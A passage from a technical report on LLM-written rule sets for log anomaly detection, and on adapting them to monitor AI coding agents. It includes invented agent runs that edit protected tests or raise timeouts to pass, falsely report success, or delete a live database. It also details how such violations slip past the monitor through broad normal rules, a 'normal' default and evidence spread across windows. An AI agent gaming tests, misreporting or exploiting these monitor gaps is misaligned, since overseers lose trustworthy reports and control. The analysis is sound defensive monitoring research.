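1. It groups similar windows. From each line it takes the two most frequent tokens, which here are strings separated by spaces, and it describes the window by the ten most frequent of these. Windows with the same ten tokens form a cluster. In up to four rounds, CodeAD merges clusters that share enough tokens: at least nine in the first round, at least six in the fourth.
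2. From the largest cluster of normal windows it picks an anchor, the window with the highest ratio of unique tokens to all tokens. Huang and colleagues expect a varied window to represent its cluster better than a repetitive one.
3. It adds the four windows in the cluster that are most similar to the anchor, then the five anomalous windows that are most similar on average to those five. The similarity of two windows with token sets A and B is |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, so two windows that share eight of their ten tokens score 8/12, or 0.67.
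4. The model receives these ten windows, describes a rule in words and then writes a function that implements it. It does this twice, which gives two independent candidates.
5. A program runs each candidate on the ten windows. If the function crashes or gets a window wrong, the model receives the code, the error messages and the misclassified windows, and revises the function until all ten verdicts are right.
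6. The program runs the candidate on all the other normal training windows. If it recognises too few, CodeAD asks the model for a more general version, for example one that matches any IP address instead of a particular one. If the new version fails too, CodeAD abandons the attempt and samples new windows.
7. The program runs the surviving candidates on separate validation windows and rejects any normal rule that returns true on even one anomalous window. Of the rest, it keeps the one that recognises the most normal windows.
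8. It removes the windows that the new rule covers and starts again with the largest remaining cluster. It stops when few windows are left or when it has 200 rules.

The abnormal rules come from the same procedure with the labels swapped.

CodeAD gives the model few counterexamples. If a rule misclassifies any of its ten windows, CodeAD shows the model which ones. If the rule recognises too few of the other training windows, CodeAD returns the rule's code and the same ten windows, but not the windows the rule missed. If the rule misclassifies a validation window, CodeAD rejects it and gives the model no feedback. Unlike classical counterexample-guided synthesis, CodeAD requires the next candidate to correct past mistakes only on the ten windows, and it uses the rest of the data to filter rules.

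The filter on validation windows is also sensitive to wrong labels. If an anomalous validation window is mislabelled as normal, CodeAD rejects every abnormal rule that correctly fires on it. A single wrong label causes the same problem in the classical algorithm.

Once the rules are finished, the monitor applies them in a fixed order:

```python
def verdict(window):
    if any(rule(window) for rule in normal_rules):
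        return "normal"
    if any(rule(window) for rule in abnormal_rules):
        return "abnormal"
    return "normal"
```

Huang and colleagues chose the last line, which counts a window that matches no rule as normal, to limit false alarms, since anomalies are rare. It also means that an anomaly no rule covers raises no alert, and that a normal rule changes the result only when it overrides an abnormal rule. Each normal rule therefore acts as an exception to all the abnormal rules.

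One abnormal rule that CodeAD wrote for the Thunderbird supercomputer has two parts. The first looks for a line in which a kernel component reports a failure with return code -254. The second fires if at least ten of the window's 20 lines contain "Inappropriate ioctl for device" or "Connection refused". A one-sentence comment above each part explains it.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

Huang and colleagues tested CodeAD on three public datasets. BGL comes from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer and Hadoop from a cluster of five machines. They used the earliest 10 million of Thunderbird's more than 200 million log messages. They split each dataset into training, validation and test windows in the ratio 6:1:3, ran every experiment three times and reported the averages. The eight baselines included detectors with hand-written rules, trained classifiers and AdaptiveLog, which combines a small language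 model with a large one. The table covers CodeAD and three of the baselines, and each cell gives F1, precision and recall, in that order, as percentages.

| Detector | BGL | Hadoop | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAD with gpt-5-mini | 92.6 / 96.2 / 89.4 | 97.3 / 100 / 94.7 | 87.0 / 99.3 / 77.5 |
| CodeAD with gpt-5 | 94.8 / 99.0 / 90.9 | 96.5 / 100 / 93.2 | 82.1 / 96.9 / 71.2 |
| AdaptiveLog | 92.5 / 92.3 / 92.7 | 91.9 / 92.2 / 91.7 | 81.8 / 81.9 / 81.7 |
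| Logistic regression | 90.4 / 88.9 / 91.9 | 72.5 / 58.8 / 94.7 | 30.2 / 94.8 / 18.0 |
| BDA Assist (hand-written rules) | 61.2 / 44.2 / 99.7 | 17.8 / 9.8 / 100 | 10.1 / 5.3 / 99.8 |

With gpt-5-mini, the default model, CodeAD's F1 is on average 3.6 points higher than AdaptiveLog's. Almost all of the gain comes from Hadoop and Thunderbird, and the difference on BGL is only 0.1 points. The gain comes mostly from higher precision. CodeAD misses more anomalies than AdaptiveLog on both BGL and Thunderbird, and on Thunderbird it misses 22.5% of them. The hand-written rules catch nearly all anomalies but raise so many false alarms that the real anomalies are hard to find. Huang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

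The filtering explains much of CodeAD's precision. The validation set for Thunderbird, a tenth of the data, has about 52,000 windows, nearly all of them normal, and a rule for detecting anomalies is kept only if it flags none of the normal ones. A repair loop for agent logs could use the same step with almost no extra work if the labels were available.

These precision figures don't carry over to a deployment, but the false-positive rate might, and we can estimate an upper limit for it. Flagging every window would give a precision equal to the share of anomalous windows, and a detector that catches nearly all the anomalies can hardly have a lower precision than that. BDA Assist, which caught nearly all of them on Thunderbird, had a precision of 5.3%, so at most about 5.3% of the test windows there are anomalous. CodeAD's precision and recall then imply a false-positive rate of at most about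 0.03%. If the same rates held where one window in 10,000 is anomalous, at least a fifth of the alerts would be right. CodeAD would then be a usable monitor, though it would miss more than a fifth of the anomalies. On BGL, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 2.2%, which is too high to be informative.

Rules also run quickly. On a machine without a GPU, CodeAD took 597 seconds to process Thunderbird's 155,129 test windows, while BDA Assist took 2,350. BDA Assist spent nearly all its time on log parsing, which extracts the template behind each line, whereas CodeAD works on the raw text. BDA Assist was faster on the smaller datasets, taking 380 seconds on BGL to CodeAD's 527, and 13 seconds on Hadoop to CodeAD's 178. Averaged over the datasets, CodeAD took 3.2% as long as AdaptiveLog, although running a language model without a GPU puts AdaptiveLog at a disadvantage. Agent logs already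 keep tool names and event types in separate fields, so a monitor for them would save less time by skipping the parser, but it would still avoid calling a language model on every window.

Writing the rules cost an average of $3.99 per dataset with gpt-5-mini and $38.55 with gpt-5, which didn't produce better rules overall. CodeAD also worked with much weaker models. It reached an average F1 of 89.3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. Running the model locally would be useful for agent logs, which often contain private code and conversations that a company would not want to send to an outside provider. All these models are more than a year old, and the costs don't include labeling, because the datasets came with labels.

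This test is narrow even for system logs. *AnomalyGen* (Li, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that public benchmark datasets cover less than 10% of the log templates in the source code of their systems. Huang and colleagues also left out HDFS, a widely used dataset from a distributed file system, because its labels apply to whole sessions instead of windows. Many violations by agents also have to be judged over a whole session, since an edit may be forbidden only because of an instruction hundreds of entries earlier.

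### Ablations of repair and contrastive sampling

Huang and colleagues removed parts of CodeAD one at a time and measured F1 again, using gpt-5-mini.

| Version | BGL | Hadoop | Thunderbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.6 | 97.3 | 87.0 |
| No repair | 85.8 | 97.0 | 30.4 |
| No refinement for generality | 89.1 | 93.1 | 82.7 |
| One candidate instead of two | 87.7 | 95.4 | 83.7 |
| Simpler clustering | 88.4 | 95.6 | 82.1 |
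| No windows of the opposite label | 86.5 | 67.9 | 35.6 |

Removing the repair step lowers the score on Thunderbird from 87.0 to 30.4, but on Hadoop by only 0.3 points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Hadoop's smaller number of messages and templates. The large drop on Thunderbird is weaker evidence for learning from counterexamples than it first appears, because the step repairs both functions that crash and functions that run but give a wrong verdict. Only the second kind of repair is learning from counterexamples in the sense relevant here. An experiment in which the model could repair crashes but received no misclassified windows would separate the two effects, but Huang and colleagues did not report one. They also don't explain whether the version without repair discards a function that fails on its ten windows or passes it on to the later checks, and these two choices would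 test different things.

Repairs seem to be rare, judging by their cost. With gpt-5-mini, they cost 3 cents per dataset, compared with $3.37 for writing the functions and 60 cents for refining them. If a repair costs about as much as a first attempt, CodeAD makes about one repair for every hundred functions. Huang and colleagues think repairs cost little because the model usually writes valid code. The model must also usually get all ten windows right on the first attempt, because a wrong verdict would trigger a repair.

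Repair is rare, so it is strange that it accounts for 57 points of F1. The result on Thunderbird may depend heavily on a single rule. Without repair, F1 was 30.4, which means recall was about 18% if precision stayed above 90%. Logistic regression had a recall of 18.0% on the same data. Other changes to CodeAD also lowered F1. It was 31.5 when Qwen3-235B wrote the rules, and it ranged from 34.2 to 80.1 across six variants of how CodeAD selects windows. These results would make sense if one common kind of fault made up most of Thunderbird's anomalies and each version of CodeAD either found a rule for it or didn't. CodeAD wrote only six abnormal rules for Thunderbird, so losing one could lower F1 a lot.

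Huang and colleagues report the mean of three runs but not the individual scores. This mean could come from three runs that each scored about 30, or from one normal run at 87 and two that found almost nothing. In the second case, repair would be preventing occasional severe failures rather than improving rules in general. Either would be a good reason to keep the repair step, which adds almost no overhead, but neither shows that successive counterexamples steadily improve a rule.

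The evidence for contrastive sampling is more consistent. Without windows of the opposite label, F1 fell on all three datasets, including by 29 points on Hadoop, where no other change in the table made much difference. A small amount of contrast seems to be enough, since F1 on Thunderbird was still 79.4 when the model received one normal and one anomalous window instead of five of each. However, removing the windows of the opposite label also weakens the first test, which uses the same ten windows as the prompt. Without them, a function that always returns true would pass. Part of the loss may therefore come from the weaker test rather than from a less informative prompt.

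Refinement and the second candidate each add between 2 and 5 points. After refinement, 46% of the rules on BGL, 55% on Thunderbird and all of those on Hadoop covered more windows. A second candidate helped here, but in the regular-expression experiments of Liu and colleagues, ten candidates per round did no better than one. CodeAD may gain more because it chooses between its candidates using windows that the model has never seen. With three runs and no measure of spread, some of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

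The settings matter as much as the components. Describing each window by four tokens instead of ten lowered F1 on Thunderbird by 52.5 points, and allowing only one round of merging lowered F1 on BGL by 18.3 points. Huang and colleagues chose the settings by trial, and their defaults scored best in these comparisons. They don't specify which windows they used to choose them. If they used the test windows, the main results are somewhat too high, because the settings were chosen to suit those windows. A team with a new kind of log would have to find its own settings, and would need labelled windows for that too.

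Instead of showing the model individual mistakes, a system can summarise them. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (2026) describes a loop for time series, which are sequences of measurements. Each round starts with an analysis of how the current rules behave. The model receives the rules and this analysis, then revises the rules, for instance by lowering a threshold that makes a rule too cautious. This resembles AutoCedar's instructions to tighten or loosen a policy. Such an analysis would also let CodeAD use the thousands of training windows that a rule fails to recognise, which are too many to fit in a prompt.

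### Inconsistent figures in the CodeAD paper

The paper reports conflicting F1 scores for CodeAD with gpt-5. On BGL, the score is 94.8 in the main table but 97.7 in the comparison of language models. The main table's precision of 99.0% and recall of 90.9% match 94.8. The paper also gives gpt-5's average F1 as both 92.1 and 91.1, and only 91.1 is consistent with 94.8. The higher average puts gpt-5 just 0.2 points behind gpt-5-mini's 92.3, but the real gap is probably 1.2 points.

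The row for gpt-4o-mini has a larger discrepancy. Its three scores are 93.7, 83.4 and 81.6, which average 86.2, but the table prints 71.7. That average would be right if one of the scores were 43.6 points lower. Other versions collapsed on Thunderbird so often that an error in a score is as plausible as an error in the average. In the text on the number of sampled windows, F1 on Thunderbird with the default of five is 85.0 instead of 87.0. The stopping condition can't be right either, because if CodeAD stopped writing normal rules once fewer than 99% of the normal windows remained, the search would end after the first 1%. Presumably the search stops once the rules cover 99%.

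These problems don't overturn the results for gpt-5-mini, whose precision, recall, F1 and average agree to within rounding, but anyone comparing language models should recalculate the averages. No corrected version seems to have appeared since the preprint of 27 October 2025. The University of Luxembourg's repository still listed Huang and colleagues' paper as an e-print in April 2026, and co-author Minghua He's website still listed it as a preprint in May 2026.

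### LogRules: rules in plain English

*LogRules* (Huang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) also learns rules from labelled logs, but has a language model apply them. GPT-4o-mini reads labelled log lines and writes rules in English. It then classifies the training data with these rules and reports which ones it used, so that the most frequently used rules can go first in the list. A smaller model with about 8 billion parameters receives the list in its prompt and classifies new lines.

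Small models followed rules poorly, so Huang, Zhang and Zhao fine-tuned theirs. They collected correct answers that the larger model gave when its prompt contained the rules, and wrong answers that it gave when its prompt contained examples instead. The training raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered the probability of the wrong ones.

They tested the result on 2,000 lines from BGL and 2,000 from Spirit, another supercomputer.

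| Dataset | Anomalous lines | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of GPT-4o without the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 147 | 76.4% | 85.7% | 80.8% | 46.5% |
| Spirit | 20 | 69.0% | 100% | 81.6% | 55.6% |

The gain over GPT-4o is large, but the samples are small. On Spirit, the figures correspond to 20 correct alerts and 9 false ones. Huang, Zhang and Zhao did not report an anomaly-detection run that used the rules without the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The BGL score can't be compared with CodeAD's 92.6, because CodeAD classified windows of 20 lines and used far more data.

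The eight resulting rules all have the same form, for example "If log contains 'data TLB error interrupt', then label as 'Anomalous'". A computer could apply all eight with a text search, at practically no cost and with the same verdict every time. LogRules instead uses a neural network to apply them, at an estimated $0.00009 per line. Huang, Zhang and Zhao mention a cloud system that produces 100 to 200 million lines an hour. At that price, monitoring it would cost $9,000 to $18,000 an hour.

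Having a language model apply the rules also makes them harder to audit, because the text of the rules doesn't determine the verdict. On BGL, the precision and recall correspond to about 39 false alarms. The rules may be too broad and match those lines, or the model may have flagged the lines for some other reason. If the rules were executable, an auditor could run them to find out which. In a related experiment on log parsing, one of the small models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, often responded to the rules by writing a Python program to carry them out. LogRules couldn't run the program, so the attempt counted as a failure when the model gave no other answer.

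English rules might be more useful for agent logs than for these datasets. A text search can't reliably check a condition such as "the user gave permission to change the tests", but a language model could judge it. LogRules provides no evidence on this, because none of the rules it learned for detecting anomalies needed such a judgement.

### LogSemFuse: rules built from four conditions

Jabri, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LogSemFuse*, restrict what a rule can express. Their system first converts each log line to an event type, so that a session becomes a sequence of types. It then groups similar anomalous sessions and asks GPT-4o-mini to describe what each group has in common and propose rules. A rule may combine only four kinds of condition:

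- `contains_ngram`: certain events occur directly after one another.
- `ordered_subset`: certain events occur in a given order, possibly with others in between.
- `min_count`: an event occurs at least a given number of times.
- `absent_within`: an expected event is missing from a nearby stretch of the log.

This small language can express the rule about changed tests from the beginning of this report as `ordered_subset(command_failed, test_file_edited)`. If the log recorded a permission as an event, `absent_within` could exclude permitted edits. The language's small size makes rules easy to check, and a complete checker is also more feasible because every condition concerns a finite list of event types. But every rule is still limited by gaps in the code that turns log entries into events, such as a failure to recognise `sed` edits.

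LogSemFuse discards a proposed rule if it has the wrong format or mentions event types that don't exist. Jabri and colleagues do not describe testing individual rules on labelled sessions or repairing them, so a rule that gives wrong verdicts can enter the monitor. The way the monitor combines the rules with three other signals offers some protection. These signals are an existing anomaly detector, a list of short event sequences that are more common in anomalous sessions, and GPT-4o-mini's assessment of the session. The monitor raises an alert when any, a certain number, or all of the four signals fire, depending on which option worked best on validation data.

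Jabri and colleagues added LogSemFuse to four existing detectors and tested each on three datasets. They trained on the earliest 70% of sessions and tested on the latest 20%, so no rule could be learned from later data. F1 improved in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and in the twelfth it was already perfect. The final scores were 0.91 to 0.99 on HDFS, 1.00 for every detector on BGL, and 0.86 to 1.00 on Liberty, which contains logs from another supercomputer. The detectors had missed anomalous sessions 2,081 times in total, and LogSemFuse caught all but 25 of these.

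The perfect scores on BGL are less impressive than they look because Jabri and colleagues grouped the log by compute node, which made 66% of the sessions anomalous. Flagging every session would give an F1 of 0.79, the same score as LogBERT, one of the original detectors. The logs an agent monitor checks will almost never contain such a high share of anomalous sessions.

Removing the rules lowered F1 on BGL from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.97. With LogBERT, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.81 on HDFS and to 0.83 on Liberty, but with the other three detectors on HDFS it barely changed. Removing the list of short event sequences often had a larger effect, and LogBERT's F1 on HDFS fell to 0.36 without it. That list came from counting, without a language model, so a team building a monitor should probably try counting first.

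One session from Liberty shows where rules help. Five of its 49 lines reported a job scheduler failure, and the rest were routine. The existing detector's suspicion score, averaged over the whole session, was 0.48, below its threshold of 0.55, so it did not flag the session. A rule that looked for the failure message fired regardless of the routine lines. Averaging would similarly dilute the signal from a forbidden edit in a long agent run, and a rule would have the same advantage.

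LogSemFuse still needs a language model after deployment, because it calls GPT-4o-mini for every new session. Jabri and colleagues report that the whole system adds less than 6 seconds to processing HDFS, whose test set has about 33,000 sessions. No language model could process that many sessions so quickly, so the measurement must rely on stored answers. The system stores each answer under the session's exact identifier, so it can't reuse that answer for a new session. Across the full evaluation, LogSemFuse used 286 million tokens on HDFS alone, while CodeAD used about 4 million per dataset.

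Most of this expense looks avoidable, because on these logs a language model was much more useful for writing rules than for judging sessions. When the language model did not judge sessions, F1 stayed the same on BGL and fell by at most 0.02 on HDFS. The largest drop was on Liberty, where LogBERT's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

Jabri and colleagues also asked 14 people, mostly doctoral students, to compare LogSemFuse's explanations of ten anomalous sessions with explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote directly. On a scale of one to five, the participants gave LogSemFuse 4.13 for overall quality and GPT-4o-mini 3.06. They rated how convincing and clear the explanations were, but were not asked to find mistakes in the rules, which an auditor would have to do.

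### Applying the method to agent logs

CodeAD's supply of labels would be the hardest part to reproduce for agents. On Thunderbird, the training and validation sets together hold about 360,000 labelled windows. A team that labels agent logs by hand might have 500 normal windows for validation. A rule that raises no false alarm on 500 independent windows could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.6%, which would allow up to 6,000 false alerts in a deployment with a million windows. The strict filter behind CodeAD's precision would therefore be much less effective.

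Synthetic anomalies may reduce the need for labels. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method for time series in which a language model repeatedly edits a short Python program and a fixed test harness scores each version. The search needs no real anomaly labels because a generator supplies artificial anomalies. For agent logs, a similar method could insert forbidden actions, such as an edit to a protected test, into ordinary runs. This would take little effort and the labels would be correct by construction, but the learned rules would cover only the kinds of violation that somebody had thought to insert.

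Clustering would also need changes. In a system log, the most frequent tokens are usually fixed words from the templates, so windows that share them record similar events. In an agent log, the most frequent tokens may come from a file the agent read. Clustering could then group two windows because the agents worked on the same project, even if they did quite different things. Using tool names, exit codes and types of file path instead of raw words would probably work better, and the structured fields already contain most of these.

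Agent log entries are also longer. If an entry averages 1,000 tokens, ten windows of 20 entries fill 200,000 tokens, which is more than many models handle well. Shortening the entries would solve this but might remove the changed line that makes an edit a violation.

The largest difference is in the rules. On Hadoop, every abnormal rule that CodeAD wrote matches keywords, and so do all eight rules from LogRules. Programs that fail tend to print error messages, so searching for the right words finds many failures. In the invented run about `parse_price`, the last messages are "1 passed" and "Fixed. All tests pass." The only error message comes from the test that correctly detected the bug, and it would appear in any honest attempt to fix that bug. To find the violation, a rule must relate the test failure to the edit that follows it and to the instruction that forbids the edit.

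## Failures that contrastive window sampling misses

CodeAD learns its rules from the windows it samples, so the sampling partly determines which failures the monitor can detect. It is likely to miss six kinds of failure. Three of these misses follow directly from the design, although nobody has measured how often they happen. The other three are inferred or based on experiments with other detectors. No published test on agent logs appears to cover any of the six.

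| Failure | Why the monitor misses it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Type absent from the labelled logs | The loop has no example from which to write or test a rule | Experiments on other detectors |
| Rare type | CodeAD starts with the largest clusters and stops before it has covered every window | Inference from the design |
| Failure unlike any anchor | The model never reads a similar window | Inference from the design |
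| Evidence spread over several windows | No single window shows the violation | Follows from the window length |
| New failure that matches a normal rule | The abnormal rules never run on it | Follows from the order of the rules |
| New failure that matches no rule | The default verdict is "normal" | Follows from the default |

### Failure types absent from the labelled logs

If one type of failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 windows and a team labels 6,000 windows at random, the chance that none of them contains this failure is (1 − 0.0001)^6000, or about 55%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team would have to label about 30,000 windows. A single example may not be enough, because CodeAD normally shows the model five similar windows with the same label. To have a 95% chance of finding at least five examples, the team would have to label about 92,000 windows.

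These figures are correct only if failures occur independently, but in agent logs they probably come in bursts. If every affected run contains ten failing windows and the team labels whole runs, the chance that 6,000 labeled windows include no failures rises to about 94%.

The earlier calculation of error rates used 1 in 10,000 as the rate for all anomalies together. At that rate, a sample of 6,000 random windows would contain no anomalies more than half the time. Teams will therefore look where failures are more common, such as in user complaints or in runs that another detector has flagged. This produces more examples, but only of failures that a user or a detector can already recognise.

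A team can estimate what it has missed with the Good-Turing method, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n observed failures include f₁ types that occurred exactly once, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new type is about f₁/n. Suppose a team has collected 40 violations: 20 edits to protected tests, 9 false reports of success, 3 connections to a forbidden address, 2 deleted logs and 6 types that occurred once each. The estimate is 6/40, or 15%. The method in effect treats one of the 40 violations, chosen at random, as the next failure, and there is a 6 in 40 chance that the other 39 include none of its type.

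The estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be from 2% to 28%. The method also assumes that the violations are independent and that future ones will come from the same mix. Several reports of one incident would make its type look common and make the estimate too low. The estimate also depends on how the team defines a type, since counting `sed` edits separately from other test edits could add another type that occurred once. The count excludes failures that reviewers don't recognise as failures.

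Experiments on other kinds of data show how much worse detectors can do on new types of anomaly. *IMPACT* (2026) compares time-series detectors on anomaly types that were in the training data and types that were not. It measures AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal case, so guessing gets 50%. On one dataset, the detector WSAD-DT scored 97% on known types and 61% on new ones, while the paper's own method fell from nearly 100% to 76%. Two other detectors did better on the new types, but they barely beat guessing on the known ones.

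A new log message doesn't always mean a new type of failure, however. *FAME* (2026) reports that 79.8% of the anomalous test lines in BGL come from templates that were absent from the data used to set up its detector. The detector compares lines by meaning and still caught 97.7% of these, because the new messages shared much of their vocabulary with known failures. A keyword rule could work for the same reason. But an agent that raises a test's timeout instead of editing the test may produce log entries that share no words with earlier violations.

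### Rare types and failures unlike any anchor

CodeAD apparently stops writing abnormal rules when fewer than 0.5% of the anomalous training windows remain uncovered. If there are 1,000 anomalous windows, a type of anomaly with four examples can end up without a rule.

A rare anomaly type can also fail to get a rule at an earlier stage. CodeAD accepts an abnormal rule only if it recognises a minimum share of the remaining anomalous windows, though Huang and colleagues don't give the value. If the minimum were 5%, a perfect rule for a type with 20 examples would fail while 1,000 anomalous windows remained, because it would recognise only 2% of them. It would pass once rules for more common types had reduced the number to 400 or fewer. That may never happen. After a failed attempt, CodeAD goes back to the largest cluster, and its published description includes no way to skip a cluster, so one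 that the model can't describe could stop the loop from reaching the smaller ones.

The model also reads very few windows. With gpt-5-mini, CodeAD averaged 66 rounds of sampling per dataset with ten windows in each, so the model read at most about 660 windows per dataset, or 0.4% of the average training set. A failure unlike any anchor can still raise an alert if a rule happens to be general enough, but the model will have written that rule without seeing a similar failure.

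Token overlap makes this worse for agent logs, because it can match windows by project instead of by behaviour. Suppose each window has ten tokens, and an agent cheats by editing a test in a shop's pricing code. A window from an honest run on the same code might share eight tokens with the cheating window, such as `parse_price` and `cents`, which gives a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67. A window in which an agent cheats in the same way on a calendar program might share only three, such as `test`, `run` and `file`. That gives a similarity of 3/17, or 0.18, which is below CodeAD's threshold of 0.2. Token overlap would find a good normal window for contrast but miss the second example of the violation, and the model might write a rule about prices.

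CodeAD may also discard the words that determine whether an action is allowed, because it keeps only the two most frequent tokens from each line. "Change the tests" and "Do not change the tests" differ by only two words. Comparing windows by meaning, as the detector in *FAME* does, would help with synonyms, but two windows about prices would still look alike.

### Evidence spread over several windows

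In another invented run, a user asks an agent to empty the test database. At step 3, the agent opens a settings file, and the log shows that the variable `DATABASE_URL` points to the live customer database. At step 60, the agent runs `psql $DATABASE_URL -c "DELETE FROM orders"`. Reading the settings is routine, and the deletion would be correct if the variable pointed to the test database, so the failure is visible only when both steps are read together.

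If each step is one log entry, a window needs at least 58 entries to contain both step 3 and step 60. With windows of 20 entries, step 3 falls in the first window and step 60 in the third, and overlapping the windows doesn't help. Longer windows only partly solve the problem. If windows of L entries follow one another from a random starting point, the chance that one contains both steps is 1 − 57/L, which is 43% for windows of 100 entries.

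It is also unclear how to label the windows. If the team marks the run as a violation and copies that label to every window, most of the windows labelled anomalous contain nothing wrong. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) describes the same problem for individual log lines in datasets that label whole sequences. In CodeAD, these labels would also make the validation step reject any normal rule that correctly recognised one of these harmless windows.

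Judging whole runs avoids both problems, but it makes the prompt longer and leaves fewer labelled cases. Ten runs of 200 entries take up ten times as much of the prompt as ten windows of 20, which may already be too long. The 6,000 labelled windows would become only 600 labelled runs.

Summaries of runs require far fewer resources. For example, *anomaly detection log datasets*, the code that accompanies *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2024), counts how often each type of event occurs in an HDFS session and compares the counts with those of normal sessions. This catches 99.0% of the anomalous sessions with a false-positive rate of 0.25%. However, the 575,061 HDFS sessions have only 666 different sets of counts. Agent runs vary much more, so unusual counts would be weaker evidence of a problem.

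Another option is to carry selected facts forward. Ordinary code could record at step 3 that `DATABASE_URL` points to a live database and attach that fact to every later window. This takes little computation, but somebody has to know in advance which facts will matter.

### Failures that match a normal rule or no rule

CodeAD's monitor runs the normal rules first, so a normal rule that is too broad can hide a failure that an abnormal rule would have caught. For agent logs, the loop might learn this normal rule from honest bug fixes:

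```python
def ordinary_bug_fix(window):
    codes = [e["exit_code"] for e in window if "exit_code" in e]
    paths = [e["path"] for e in window if e.get("tool") == "edit_file"]
    return (1 in codes and codes[-1] == 0 and len(paths) > 0
            and not any(p.startswith("tests/") for p in paths))
```

The normal rule returns true if a command fails, the agent edits a file outside `tests/`, and the last command succeeds. An agent that raises a timeout in `pytest.ini` until the failing test passes meets all three conditions. The monitor may have an abnormal rule that protects every configuration file, but that rule never runs on this window. Validation would reject the normal rule only if the labelled logs included such a case.

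CodeAD wrote 80 normal rules but only 6 abnormal ones on Thunderbird, 68 and 15 on BGL, and 23 and 5 on Hadoop. If each of 80 normal rules independently had a 1% chance of matching a new failure, there would be a 55% chance that at least one matched it. Real rules overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with the number of rules. Running the abnormal rules first would prevent this, although the normal rules could then no longer cancel false alarms.

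New failures that match no rule would raise an alert if the default verdict were "abnormal". One of Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger's scripts takes a similar approach on BGL. It samples 1% of the normal log events at random and flags every other event whose type is not in the sample. According to *anomaly detection log datasets*, it catches 348,532 of the 348,698 anomalous events, with a false-positive rate of 0.11%. The script learns only from normal events, so it can catch a failure without earlier examples of it.

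The same method finds only 36% of the anomalous sessions in HDFS, where most of them consist of familiar events. It would also raise many false alarms on agent logs, because an agent often has a good reason to use a new command, as in the earlier example of `git bisect`. Even the BGL result is probably optimistic, because the random sample includes normal events from the whole recording period, while a deployed monitor can learn only from the past.

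### Evidence from recall, data splits and shifting behaviour

CodeAD's recall of 77.5% on Thunderbird is consistent with these blind spots but doesn't show which is responsible. Hand-written rules caught nearly all of the anomalies, so simple rules can find most of the windows that CodeAD missed. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the missed windows matched a normal rule and how many matched no rule. Those counts would show whether to change the order of the rules or the default verdict.

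How well this recall figure predicts performance on new failures depends on how the researchers split the data. *Try with Simpler* (2023) describes shuffling all log sequences before splitting them as common practice, but avoids it. Shuffling can put nearly identical windows from one incident in both the training and test sets, so the test mostly measures whether a detector recognises failures it has already seen. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares random splits with stricter ones. For HDFS, the stricter split keeps all sessions with the same event counts on one side. For BGL, it uses the first 70% of windows for training and the rest for testing.

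Huang and colleagues give the proportions of their split but don't say whether the test windows come after the training windows in time. They follow earlier work, including Le and Zhang's *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022), which used both random and chronological splits. Le and Zhang cut about 10 million Thunderbird messages into windows of 100 lines. In chronological order, the first 80% of these windows included 816 anomalous windows and the last 20% only 27. If CodeAD's split was chronological, its recall may depend on a small number of anomalies, and if the split was random, its recall is weak evidence of how well it detects new types of failure.

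Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger analysed six public log datasets and found that most anomalies have little to do with the order of events, and that simple methods can detect them. A high score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method can find violations that depend on order, such as editing a test after it fails.

Some newer tests change normal behaviour between training and testing. In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) recorded the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by web applications running in a cloud. They trained eight detectors on WordPress 6.2 and tested them on other applications, older versions and different container software, which isolates applications from one another. The tests included 20 attack scenarios. F1 fell by up to 34 points. The table gives precision and recall, in that order, as percentages for three of the detectors.

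| Detector | Same system as in training | Different container software (cri-o) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 96 / 93 | 52 / 95 |
| Variational autoencoder | 100 / 98 | 52 / 100 |
| Autoencoder | 99 / 89 | 54 / 74 |

About half of the test traces appear to be attacks, since another detector that flagged nearly every trace had 50% precision. With that mix, DeepLog's false-positive rate rose from about 4% to more than 80%.

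DeepLog and the variational autoencoder flag unfamiliar behaviour as suspicious, so they kept catching attacks after the change, which mostly caused false alarms. CodeAD labels unfamiliar windows as normal, so the same change would probably make it miss more failures, without a flood of alerts to show that the rules were out of date. Yu and colleagues did not test rules like CodeAD's, so this is an inference.

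Yu and colleagues tested retraining, with mixed results. After the switch to cri-o, retraining the variational autoencoder on half of the new training traces raised its F1 from 69% to between 89% and 94%. With only a tenth of the traces from a new application, its F1 on that application fell from 93% to between 57% and 90%, depending on how the researchers chose the traces. Training took about a minute, which they describe as negligible compared with the work of labelling.

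### Reviewing unmatched windows and changing the sample

Huang and colleagues suggest that engineers looking for the cause of an incident manually investigate unmatched windows first. A monitor could support this continuously by returning "review" instead of "normal" for these windows. If 1% of 1,000,000 windows match no rule, reviewing all 10,000 at one minute each takes 167 hours. A random 5% sample takes about eight hours. If 20 of the unmatched windows contain a new type of failure, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one, which would be enough to start work on a rule. The workload would grow whenever a new model or tool changed the agents' behaviour, and reviewers wouldn't see failures that match a normal rule.

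A team can also choose windows that differ as much as possible from those the model has already read. This finds unusual failures sooner, but many unusual windows are harmless, such as one with a very long file listing, and somebody still has to label them. Using random windows in some rounds is simpler and seems to lose little accuracy on common failures. When Huang and colleagues replaced CodeAD's sampling with ten random windows in every round, F1 fell by 2.2 points on BGL and 6.9 on Thunderbird, and stayed the same on Hadoop.

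### Generating hard cases

Li and colleagues built AnomalyGen, which generates logs from a program's source code without running the program. It finds the functions that can write log messages, and a language model works out the sequences in which those messages could appear. AnomalyGen produced 9,225 event types for Hadoop, compared with 242 in the public dataset, and 2,874 for HDFS, compared with 30.

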